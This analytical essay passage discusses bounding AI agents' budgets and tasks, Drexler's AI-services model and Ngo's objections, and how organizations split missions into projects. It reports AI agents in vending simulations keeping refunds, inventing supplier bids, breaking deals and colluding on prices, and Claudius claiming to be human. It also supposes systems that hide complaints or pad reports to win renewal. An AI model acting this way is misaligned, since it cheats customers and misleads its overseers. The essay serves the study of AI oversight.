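The failures show only that those models didn't solve those problems at that price, not that they can't. Epoch AI later tried GPT-6 Astra with larger budgets and different setups, and the model solved three more. One was a problem that Erdős dated to 1931, and the successful attempts on it cost $405 and $1,384. The other two cost $363 and $617, and only one attempt in three succeeded on each. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions. Many of the new ones came from OpenAI's release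 of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI had stopped at the $300 limit on 12 conjectures that somebody else settled within two months.

The spending limit was also inexact. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so their software used an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that reached the limit actually cost $545 to $572. They later corrected the scores by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. But the agent had paced its work using a tool that reported its remaining budget, and the tool showed about $140 left when the agent had actually spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that an agent with the correct figure might have behaved differently.

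A budget per attempt also lets researchers calculate the cost of each success. The benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two conjectures, or roughly $10,000 each. Across all the attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 and solved five, or more than $44,000 each, though some of that money went to solving the same conjectures again. The agent made 172 attempts on 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures and solved none.

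Doubling the budget after each failed attempt would be reasonable. If a problem needs $617, attempts limited to $300, $600 and $1,200 would cost at most $300 + $600 + $617 = $1,517 in total, which is less than four times $617 for the same reason as before. This is only a guide, because the cost of solving a problem varies from one attempt to the next. And if the Lean system can neither prove nor disprove a conjecture, the doubling never ends.

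### Renewing a budget without review

A $300 limit bounds the cost of one run, but a company that automatically starts a new run every day can spend up to $109,500 a year without any run exceeding its limit. If nobody decides whether the next run should happen, limits on individual runs don't bound the process as a whole.

Adron Hall, a software developer who works with several coding agents at once, uses budgets to tell him when to check their work. In *Long-running coding agents*, Hall (2026) sets limits on time, tool calls, files changed and the number of approaches an agent tries. At each checkpoint he wants a short record of what has changed, what the agent has verified, what remains and what is blocking it, backed by commands and files he can inspect. If the agent can't report what has changed since the last checkpoint, he investigates before letting it run for another hour. He accepts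 that a large build or data migration may need hours, and considers progress against a fixed plan a better sign than elapsed time.

The agent's own view is a poor basis for a renewal decision, given how long the models that Lin and colleagues tested went on calling doomed tasks feasible. The money already spent is no reason to continue, though it often feels like one. The reviewer should ask only what the next run is likely to add and whether that is worth its cost. If the work has an endpoint, the reviewer also has to avoid the online shop's mistake of renewing after every disappointing result and stopping at the first encouraging one, because a project run that way will eventually record a success whether or not it works.

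A cap on an agent's total running time removes the need to trust each decision to renew its run. One way to set a cap is to make each renewal at most half as long as the run before it. An agent that starts with eight hours can then have four more, then two, then one, and the total stays below 16 hours however many times someone renews the run. This suits a problem that might never be solved, but not a warehouse patrol, which should be as thorough in its tenth year as in its first. The patrol's total time has no limit, so the only protection against waste is a reviewer who can say that the warehouse is empty and the patrol should end.

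Renewal can also weaken Drexler's argument that a system with a short job has no reason to keep itself running. The argument holds for a system that developers train only on the quality of each run. If they also reward it for getting renewed, the deadline would still stop each run on time, but training could favour whatever makes renewal likely, such as leaving a small part of the work unfinished or writing a report that makes the next run sound essential.

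## Can every standing goal be split into bounded tasks?

A warehouse patrol never ends, but the owner can hire the guard one night at a time. Drexler thinks people can get nearly everything they want from AI on similar terms. Most of his case is a single paragraph of his 2019 report, which he calls a brief sketch, and a later chapter adds the claim about strategy. The argument relies on five claims:

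- Delivering a service and developing the system that delivers it are separate tasks.
- Clients need both without undue cost or delay, so both have limits.
- The tasks above them have limits too. These include asking users what they want, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring quality, pooling data and upgrading the systems.
- Together, these tasks cover what people want done.
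- People keep the strategic choices.

If all five claims are true, people can pursue standing goals without giving one to any AI system.

It is easy to accept that development is separate from delivery for a translation system, because developers finish training it before anybody uses it. Drexler adds that improving a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task. The claim about delay is weaker. A client waiting for a translation wants it soon, but nobody waits for a guard to finish guarding. A guard's shift ends because the client chose to divide the work by the night, and the client could have divided it differently or not at all.

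To support the claim that bounded tasks cover everything, Drexler says he finds it difficult to identify human goals that people could serve more readily by other means. But he is referring only to bounded goals, which he contrasts with goals of optimizing the world. Keeping a network secure is neither, so his argument doesn't settle whether standing goals can be split.

### Curing cancer as many tasks

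Drexler's fullest example is medical research. Nate Soares warned that a superintelligent system given the job of curing cancer might steal resources, cover the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that curing cancer isn't a single task, and that developers are unlikely to train one generic system to do all of it. He divides biomedical work into four parts, which the table illustrates with invented tasks.

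| Part of the work | A bounded task | What might start the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Test one compound on 40 tumour samples in three weeks | A result that suggests another compound |
| Research direction | Rank this year's 60 funding proposals | Next year's budget |
| Clinical practice | Recommend a treatment for one patient | The next patient |
| Oversight | Decide whether one drug trial may begin | The next application |

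A system that tests one compound has no reason to kidnap patients. It might falsify a measurement to finish on time, but that is a smaller problem, and a second laboratory could catch it. Drexler also points out that oversight is part of the job, since laws and institutional rules already require people to approve experiments and treatments. AI tools could help by describing how a research proposal would affect patients, or by identifying the plans that most need a person's attention.

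People already divide medical research in this way, which is good evidence that the work can be split into roles but weaker evidence that it can be split into episodes. The scientist who tests the compound may remember ten years of compounds that failed, and the director who ranks the proposals has a view of where the field should be in 20 years. AI services that start each task afresh would have this knowledge only if somebody wrote it down.

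### Work that doesn't come apart cleanly

The AI researcher Richard Ngo published his objections to Drexler's report in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed with part of the model, and expected AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do nearly all of them. But he argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

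Ngo doubted that many complex tasks can be split up at all, and used his own article as an example. While writing it, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. The impression came from conversations and reading, drew on much of his background knowledge, and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another to write the article.

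Network security has the same difficulty. Suppose an employee logs in from a new city on Monday, somebody creates an extra administrator account on Thursday, and a large file leaves the network a week later. A service that examines one event at a time may reasonably pass all three. Only a worker who sees them together would suspect a break-in, and nobody knows in advance which events belong together.

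Drexler gives a partial answer. He argues that any system able to do a broad job has to divide it somehow, and that putting the job inside one opaque system only hides the divisions. His evidence includes a 2017 translation network with thousands of small subnetworks. A managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few of them, and during training the subnetworks came to specialise in different features of language, although nobody had assigned them those specialties.

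This supports Ngo at least as much as Drexler. Ngo accepts that capable systems may have parts. He objects only to requiring that people specify or understand those parts, because parts that a system learns for itself usually work better. Without that requirement, he notes, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service. The translation network divided the work among subnetworks, but none of them delivered a result that a client could check.

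### Answering a question in small steps

Factored cognition is a research programme that tests how far such division can go. A worker who receives a hard question breaks it into easier ones and passes them to other workers, who do the same until each question takes only a few minutes. Each worker then combines the answers to the questions they passed on. Suppose the question is whether a 300-page contract lets a tenant sublet. One worker might look for clauses about subletting and another for later amendments, while the worker with the original question sees only their short answers, not the contract.

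Rohin Shah, who summarized Drexler's report on LessWrong, compared the services model to such a tree, in which questions are divided until a basic system can answer every one at the bottom. Wei Dai replied that the services most important for safety might appear only near the top of the tree or outside it. If so, people could have powerful low-level services before they had the services needed to use them safely.

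Ought, a research nonprofit, tested part of the idea in 2020. It wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, then showed each participant only one step of an argument, without the review. Participants exposed some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid. Ought concluded that the method was brittle even for arguments only a few steps long.

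OpenAI tried something similar with whole books in 2021. Versions of its GPT-3 model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. A person could check the summary of a passage without reading the rest of the book. The final summaries were as good as an average human-written one for about 5% of the books, and many read like lists of events. The summary of an early chapter may leave out a detail that only becomes important later, such as a clue to a murderer's identity.

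These models are old, and current ones can read many novels in a single pass. That improves the summary because the model no longer has to split the book, so the improvement doesn't show that splitting works.

### A million moves without an error

Fine splitting has had its most striking success so far on a puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves. In 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to make every move without a mistake.

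Each call to the model covered one move. The model received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next move, and returned its move with the new position. The software discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, because these were signs of confused reasoning. It kept asking until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then passed the position from that answer to the next call.

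If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and all the wrong answers agree, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by $k$ votes is

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

The voting rule is closely related to Wald's sequential test. Suppose the model gets one move in 500 wrong. The table shows why the size of the lead matters so much. The wrong answers won't always agree, so the real chance may be a little better.

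| Lead required | Wrong moves expected in the whole puzzle | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | About 2,100 | Effectively zero |
| 2 votes | About 4 | 1.5% |
| 3 votes | About 0.008 | 99.2% |

A lead of three takes at least three answers per move, so the whole puzzle needs more than three million answers. That is a lot of computation for a puzzle that a short conventional program can solve in about a second, but the experiment showed that errors don't have to accumulate over a very long task, as long as software can correct each one before the next step depends on it.

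Three things made this possible. Every position in the puzzle has exactly one correct next move, so correct answers match and can win a vote. Each call needs only a short description of the position and the last move, so nothing it needs is lost when the previous call ends. The model also received the rule for choosing moves, so it had to carry out a plan but not devise one. Voting would have failed on any move the model usually got wrong, because the wrong answer would have won.

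Few standing goals have these features. Checking whether 400 computers have the latest patch does, so a security team could split that work very finely. But several calls can't confirm by voting whether a strange login is an attack, since they may all lack the same piece of information. Even where splitting is possible, it takes time and money, and the fixed rule is the part people would most like AI to provide.

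### The system that hands out the work

In the puzzle, an ordinary program passed each position to the next call. Ngo argues that combining powerful services to do unfamiliar tasks would require a much more capable overseer. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably arbitrarily long episodes to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it also had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them.

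Drexler's report treats much of the coordination as matching tasks to services. A system could represent both as points in a mathematical space, with each task close to the services that can do it, and then look up the nearest service. Online shops already match customers to products this way, among billions of items. If no service is close enough, the task goes to another service that builds or adapts a system to handle it, and neither step requires a planner that works for months.

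But matching doesn't produce a plan. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with an undivided one. Responding to a different critic, Drexler wrote that systems limited in time and resources can still excel at engineering design and strategic planning. Writing a plan can be a bounded task, but following it for two years is harder to bound. If a supplier fails in month seven, somebody has to notice, remember why the plan relied on that supplier, and decide which of the other steps still make sense.

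A series of short reviews could do this if each reviewer left good notes. Every month a new service would read the plan and the record, compare them with events and propose changes. Nobody has shown whether this works as well as one overseer with a continuous memory. The answer probably depends on how much of the important information the notes can hold.

### The choices that people keep

Drexler expects people to keep making strategic decisions because speed matters less for them. A missile defence system has to react faster than any person can, but a government has years to revise its nuclear strategy, which can still include instant responses to particular events. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader can choose among them without losing much. Under pressure, the leader could scan the list and choose by instinct.

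Ngo doubts that this would last. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to employ one. He expects companies to merge their narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. The agreement matters because people could choose to merge the systems even with no technical obstacle to keeping every task bounded.

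The pressure to hand decisions to software grows with how often somebody has to make them. A board can easily spend an afternoon each quarter on strategy. But suppose a company's services start 10,000 tasks a day, and a manager needs two minutes to approve each one. The approvals take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 people, so the company will soon let software start the tasks without approval. People may well keep making the strategic choices for longer, but they will have less influence if their options come from a chain of tasks that nobody checked.

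Drexler would reduce the delay by having people set objectives and monitor the process from outside, since participating in it can slow it down. He applies this to basic research on AI technology, where a new training method doesn't directly affect the outside world. He leaves out applications that do, such as running a company or defending a network.

### General models in bounded roles

When Drexler revisited his model in 2023, after language models had spread, he thought it fitted events quite well but conceded several points. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer questions. This weakened his argument that putting many abilities into one system would be too complicated, though he didn't think it refuted it. He also thought that general agents were easier to achieve than he had supposed, and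 that people would probably build them even though services made them less valuable.

Ngo argued in 2019 that if many services needed the same abilities, it would be more efficient to unify them, and language models have largely proved him right. Drexler replied that general ability makes it easier to give a system a narrow role. One model can check a contract in one run and look for faults in a program in the next, and neither run needs information from the other. The limits are set for each run, because the model itself is not limited to one task.

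Drexler developed this idea in later work, proposing "open agencies" in which AI systems fill separate roles, such as suggesting plans and criticising them, and people guide the whole. In 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that even being a generalist becomes a specialised role. In another essay from that year, *The Resource Frame*, he argued that systems can reason about goals and act on them without any drive to keep themselves going, because training rewards them for doing tasks and not for persisting. These essays make it more plausible that the same capable model can work on a standing goal for years, one bounded run at a time, but they don't show that every goal can be split this way.

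### What starts the next task

Drexler's argument, where it succeeds, establishes that each task ends. In the notation for maintenance goals, this is

$$\Box(\text{task starts} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{task ends})$$

which means that whenever a task starts, it eventually ends. The claim that the whole of the work ends is different:

$$\Diamond\Box(\text{no task is running})$$

The second formula means that after some point nothing ever runs again. A shop in which every sale takes two minutes satisfies the first formula but may never satisfy the second. So splitting a standing goal into bounded tasks does not end the goal, and something has to keep starting the tasks.

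| What starts the task | Example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A clock | A scan of the network every night | The scans continue after the company has closed the network |
| An event | An alert opens an investigation | An intruder who triggers no alert gets no investigation |
| Another AI service | A reviewer orders a repair, and the repairer orders a review | The two can keep each other busy indefinitely |
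| A person | The head of security orders a test each spring | The person forgets, or approves the test out of habit |

A bounded task can decide whether to start the next one, but something has to start that task too. However many layers the designers add, the chain leads back to something that persists, even if it is only a clock. This can help Drexler's safety argument, because a clock doesn't plan and has no reason to resist being stopped. But a clock can't tell when the goal has changed, so somebody still has to review what it starts. Ngo is in effect predicting that companies will have a capable AI system do this reviewing, because they will want it done well and cheaply.

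The tasks also pass information to each other. If each night's security service reads the previous night's notes and writes instructions for the next, a plan can last for months although no run lasts more than an hour. Drexler acknowledges that services working together might develop risky, agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he calls for more study of it. He expects the whole pool of services to drift towards preserving itself and gaining resources, much as an economy does, since software that provides value tends to survive, but he denies that this amounts to a will. The people responsible for the network would still want to be able to read and change the notes and stop the nightly runs.

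## How organizations turn missions into projects

Companies were dividing open-ended work into pieces long before AI. A company can outlive its founders, and its purpose, such as helping people hear better at a profit, is an ongoing goal. But most of its staff spend the week on tasks with a due date.

### Projects, operations and budgets

The Project Management Institute, a professional association, defines a project as a temporary endeavour "undertaken to create a unique product, service, or result". Operations are ongoing work. At a company that makes hearing aids, designing a new model is a project, while producing 2,000 a week and answering customers' calls are operations. A project team usually finishes by handing something over to operations, so completing a project often creates more ongoing work.

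Companies give ongoing operations an artificial end with the annual budget. A call centre's money, for example, runs out on 31 December, and its manager has to ask for more. Most firms start from last year's figure and argue only about the increase. Under zero-based budgeting, which Peter Pyhrr developed at Texas Instruments in the late 1960s, the manager has to justify the whole cost each time, as if the call centre were new. This is a real review, but it takes so much of managers' time that few firms do it for every operation every year.

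An artificial end can also distort the work. US federal agencies generally lose any money they haven't committed by the end of September. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on contracts in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of the year. The computing projects they bought that week had much lower quality ratings than those bought earlier in the year.

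### From a mission to a quarter's tasks

A budget limits what a department spends but doesn't specify what it should achieve. Peter Drucker, a writer on management, proposed management by objectives in *The Practice of Management* (1954). Under this system, each manager agrees with higher management on what their unit will contribute, then checks their own progress against it. Drucker thought it was a mistake to search for one right objective, and listed eight areas in which a business needs objectives, including innovation, profitability and workers' attitudes.

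Objectives and key results (OKRs) grew out of this idea. Andy Grove developed them at Intel in the 1970s, and the investor John Doerr, who had worked for him, took them to Google in 1999. The objective describes in words what a team wants to achieve, and a few key results set numerical targets for judging whether the team has achieved it. At the end of each cycle, often a quarter, the team scores each key result from 0 to 1 and writes new ones.

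The table carries the hearing-aid company's mission down to one task. The details are invented.

| Level | Example | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | People with hearing loss can follow a conversation | Never |
| Strategy | Sell simple, cheap hearing aids to first-time users over 70 | When the directors change it |
| Annual budget | £3 million for helping new users | 31 December |
| Quarterly objective | New users keep wearing their hearing aids | 30 June |
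| Key result | The share still wearing them after 60 days rises from 70% to 80% | 30 June |
| Project | Replace the printed instructions with short videos | 12 June |
| Task | Watch 20 first-time users follow a draft video | After three days |

If the share reaches 76%, the team scores 0.6 and moves on. The date is a stopping condition and the 80% target is a success criterion, but neither is an endpoint, because the company would still want the other 24% to wear their hearing aids.

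The team is also guessing that each row will help with the row above. If people give up because the hearing aids hurt, even excellent videos will leave the share at 70%. The quarter is also too short to test whether the videos help. Someone who gets a hearing aid on 12 June, when the videos appear, reaches day 60 on 11 August. The people counted on 30 June got theirs by 1 May and never saw a video. The team can wait for the next quarter's figure or count who is still wearing the hearing aid after a week, though that proxy may mislead.

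### Reviews that can end a project

A project has a planned finish, but somebody may need to end it sooner. In a stage-gate system, which the business professor Robert Cooper described in 1990, a new product passes through stages such as building a business case, development and testing. Between stages, the managers who control the money hold a meeting, called a gate, to compare the results with criteria set in advance. They can continue the project, kill it, put it on hold or send it back for more work.

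A project's sponsor is a poor judge of whether to kill it at a gate review. In an experiment by Barry Staw, published in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, business students played executives investing in one of a company's two divisions. When the chosen division did badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the choice.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, puts time limits on people as well as projects. Its mission, to prevent technological surprise, never ends, but its programme managers typically serve for three to five years. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s, wrote a set of questions for anyone proposing a programme, including how much it will cost, how long it will take, and what the midterm and final "exams" will be.

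DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles had an especially clear test of success. In 2004 the best entrant covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and the agency paid the winner $2 million. That ended the contest, but making driverless cars safe on ordinary roads has taken other organisations decades more.

### What stays undivided

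A company can cancel a project at a gate, but it still has to decide how to spend the money. The hearing-aid company could spend it on a better microphone, a cheaper battery or shops in another country, and its finished projects don't determine which to choose. That choice depends on a view of where the company is going, and someone has to keep that view up to date.

Targets can also conflict, even when each is sensible and the teams involved do their jobs well. The sales team can meet its target by selling to people whose hearing loss is too severe for a cheap device, which makes it harder for the support team to keep people wearing them. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March found that firms usually let each department pursue its own goal, accept any acceptable result, and deal with conflicting goals one at a time, rather than working out the best trade-off.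 When customers complain, the factory rushes special orders, and when costs rise, it goes back to long, steady production runs. Months may separate the two decisions, so nobody has to face the contradiction.

Pursuing goals in sequence may be better than trying to meet them all at once. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, simulated simple organizations that improve by trying changes. Those with many weakly related goals stopped changing, because almost every change made some measure worse. They started changing again when they pursued a few goals at a time or gave different goals to different units. When goals are taken in sequence, someone still has to notice when a neglected one has become urgent.

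Responsibility for the whole also stays with an organization's leaders. Since 2002, US law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports personally. They can't defend a false report by showing that every department met its targets.

### What targets do to performance

*Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (Locke and Latham, 2002) reviews 35 years of research on goals. People given specific, difficult goals consistently performed better than people told to do their best. In one of Latham's field studies, drivers were loading logging trucks to about 60% of the legal weight. After their managers set a goal of 94%, loads rose to about 90% over the following months, with no extra pay.

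Loading a truck is a familiar job, and the driver learns the result at once. Locke and Latham report that goals have a smaller effect on complex tasks, and that people need feedback and commitment for goals to work. When people don't yet know how to do a job, a hard performance target can make them do worse, and a goal such as finding five workable methods helps more. Much of managers' work is of this kind, so the truck study is weak evidence for giving them quarterly targets.

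Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues argued in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that researchers and managers had played down the harm that goals can do. Goals can narrow attention, encourage excessive risk and tempt people to cheat. In one experiment they cite, students who were given the specific goal of correcting either the grammar or the content of a paragraph missed errors of the other kind, while students told to do their best were more likely to correct both. In another, people who fell just short of a target were especially likely to overstate their results.

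Locke and Latham replied angrily that the article relied on anecdotes and blamed goals for the effects of bad management. They had a point about some of the company scandals it described, which had many causes. But the two laboratory results are about goals themselves. The students' narrow attention is also what makes goals work, because people do more of what a goal specifies partly by doing less of everything else.

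### Paying for the part that can be measured

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 how far this can go when pay depends on the target. Suppose a bank employee will willingly work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how the time is divided. The bank wants *a* hours spent selling new accounts, which it can count, and *b* hours looking after existing customers, which it can't. If the bank adds a commission α for each hour's worth of sales, and the employee's dislike of work depends only on the total hours, the employee maximizes

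$$s + \alpha a - C(a+b)$$

where *s* is the salary and *C* is the cost of effort. Moving an hour from customers to sales leaves *C* unchanged and earns α more. So for any commission above zero, however small, the employee moves every hour and *b* falls to zero.

Suppose an employee's work is worth *a* × *b* to the bank, where *a* is hours spent on sales and *b* is hours spent on service, because each is worth little without the other. On a fixed salary, the employee spends 20 hours on each, and the value is 400. With a commission on sales, the employee works 50 hours, all on sales, and the value is zero. The employee will do both only if an hour of either earns the same, and since the bank can't pay for unmeasured service, it does best to pay nothing extra for sales. Holmström and Milgrom's other remedy is to separate the jobs, with one person on commission for the measurable work and another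 on salary for the rest.

Real employees often care about customers, so the result is rarely so extreme. A field experiment in Chinese factories (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) found a smaller effect. Workers on a flat wage who were offered a bonus for quantity produced a lot more, and quality fell sharply. Workers already on piece rates increased output only slightly, and their quality didn't change.

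Wells Fargo, an American bank, pushed its branch staff to sell each household eight products. In 2016 regulators fined it $185 million because employees had opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for, and the bank later estimated that there might be 3.5 million such accounts. The model explains why staff neglected what customers needed. It doesn't cover the fake accounts because it assumes that measured sales are real. In practice, a strong incentive also rewards faking the measurement.

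### AI systems with a business to run

Some developers have given an AI agent a whole business to run instead of dividing the work into a hierarchy of projects. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, built a simulation in which an agent runs one vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025) reports that each step, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was very simple, but agents often got worse over long runs.

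The current version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $8,017. Claude Opus 5 later averaged a record $11,182. The $11,182 figure comes from press reports of a test with competing machines, where rivals may have held prices down, so it is only roughly comparable with the human estimate.

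The models also neglected what the score did not measure. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The multitask model would predict this behaviour, since Andon Labs had given each AI the mission of making more money than the others. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8, which still joined some price cartels but earned much less than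 its predecessors.

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a larger business, with 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan (CNY) to start. Simulated demand follows real sales records. Each visit to restock a machine costs 35 CNY, and deliveries to the warehouse take three days. Five models each ran the business three times, for 180 days each time. The paper compared them with fixed rules that restock every week based on the last 30 days' sales.

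| Manager | Final assets (thousand CNY) | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Fixed rules | 211 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 42% |

Every run made money, but only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock, partly by leaving machines completely empty a quarter of the time, and would have won on that target alone.

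In several cases, a model failed to revise a routine. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, including 80 more units of an item when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to hand out stock it didn't have, corrected the mistake, and made the same mistake five days later. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't claim to know how common they are. Daily growth slowed between the early and late months in 13 of the 15 runs, though changes in the weather and in stock levels could explain some of that.

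Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop that the company set up in its offices with its partner Andon Labs. A version of Claude named Claudius ran the shop and sold to real customers. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes below cost and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and better tools, and added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, who set objectives and key results such as selling 100 items in a week.

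Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but Anthropic doubts that the chief executive, Cash, was responsible. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and those gave up the whole price instead of part of it. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. They also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

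Procedures helped most. Anthropic made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer, and had a separate agent design merchandise. These are bounded tasks with a clear check. The failures came from requests nobody had planned for. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security officer job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

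Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco with two human employees. Luna had $100,000 to spend and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). It chose the stock, the decor and the staff, but failed to schedule anyone for opening day. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after someone reminded it of the rules it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). The Ukrainian site bzh.life, citing Bloomberg, put the shop's early loss at about $13,000, though the founders never expected it to make much money.

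People kept the part of this business that was not divided up. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that they signed the lease and helped with permits, and that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. If Luna breaks employment law, Andon Labs will be responsible.

### Engineers and chief executives

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that this division of labour would last. An engineer's bridge or a programmer's module can be judged on its own merits soon after it is finished, but a company's strategy can't be judged with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expected AI to gain most in jobs like the engineer's and the programmer's.

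The further ahead a forecast looks, the harder it is to get right, until even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. Beyond that point, extra intelligence helps little. Long tasks are also hard to train AI systems on. If each of 500 decisions has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one run in 150 reaches the reward, so the system gets almost nothing to learn from. In Swedish army tests, the future heads of large companies scored lower on average than future doctors, although the executives went on to earn three times as much. If a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competed with a firm run entirely by AI, the second would probably not have much advantage.

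The pay figures can support the opposite conclusion. Companies may pay chief executives so much because slightly better decisions are worth a lot across a large firm, in which case a slightly better AI would be valuable too. *AutoVend* also gives some evidence against the rule-of-thumb argument, since GPT-6.1 Sol finished 47% ahead of a sensible set of rules after six months. But a vending business reports its sales every day, and Barak and Edelman would expect AI to do well on long work with such quick feedback. Nobody has run a comparable test on decisions that take years to judge.

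A comment under the essay described how a company could use AI without giving it a long-term goal. Leaders would translate a distant aim, such as profit in ten years, into measures people can understand, such as how fast the website loads. Separate AI systems, each with its own objective, would then propose a feature, write it, test it and evaluate it. This resembles the way companies use objectives and key results (OKRs), with AI systems as the teams.

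A commenter replied that the measures themselves would cause trouble. Suppose a company trains a programming system on what users report in the first hour after a release. The system may learn to hide complaints as well as to write good code. Months later the company discovers this, marks those releases as failures and retrains the system. The reward now depends on what the company learns months after the work, so training favours a system that takes those months into account, and perhaps one that hides the evidence better, even though the company only wanted good code for the next release.

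The response in the discussion was that companies would notice the tampering and act because it would cost them money. Some surely would, but Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 people over five years for improper sales practices before it dropped its sales targets.

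## What is lost when ongoing work is split into episodes

A company that gives its AI systems one short task at a time doesn't have to reward them for what happens months later. The systems then work in episodes, bounded runs of work after which the worker keeps only what somebody wrote down. Splitting ongoing work this way can lose context, because the next worker isn't told everything, and coherence, because parts made separately may not fit together. It can also hide tradeoffs, because some drawbacks of a decision appear after the episode has ended.

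### What the next worker isn't told

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on lost context, because an illness usually outlasts a doctor's shift. *For Residents, by Residents*, a paper on a handover tool for trainee doctors, cites an estimate that a patient who stays five days passes from one doctor to another 15 times. Suppose each handover has a 98% chance of passing on a given detail, such as why a doctor stopped a drug. If nobody can recover the detail from another source, the chance that it survives all 15 handovers is $0.98^{15}$, about 74%.

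Written notes don't fully solve this. The paper also cites findings that four in five handover sheets contained an error, and that half were inaccurate or out of date within six hours on an average night shift, mostly because the patient's drugs had changed.

*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a large test of a remedy. Nine hospitals in the United States and Canada taught their trainee children's doctors a handover routine called I-PASS, whose letters stand for five things to cover:

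- **Illness severity.**
- **Patient summary.**
- **Action list.**
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans**, meaning what might go wrong and what to do then.
- **Synthesis by receiver**, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, then counted errors again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. The hospitals started on different dates. A nurse at each hospital searched the medical records and incident reports, and two doctors classified each incident without knowing whether it came before or after the training.

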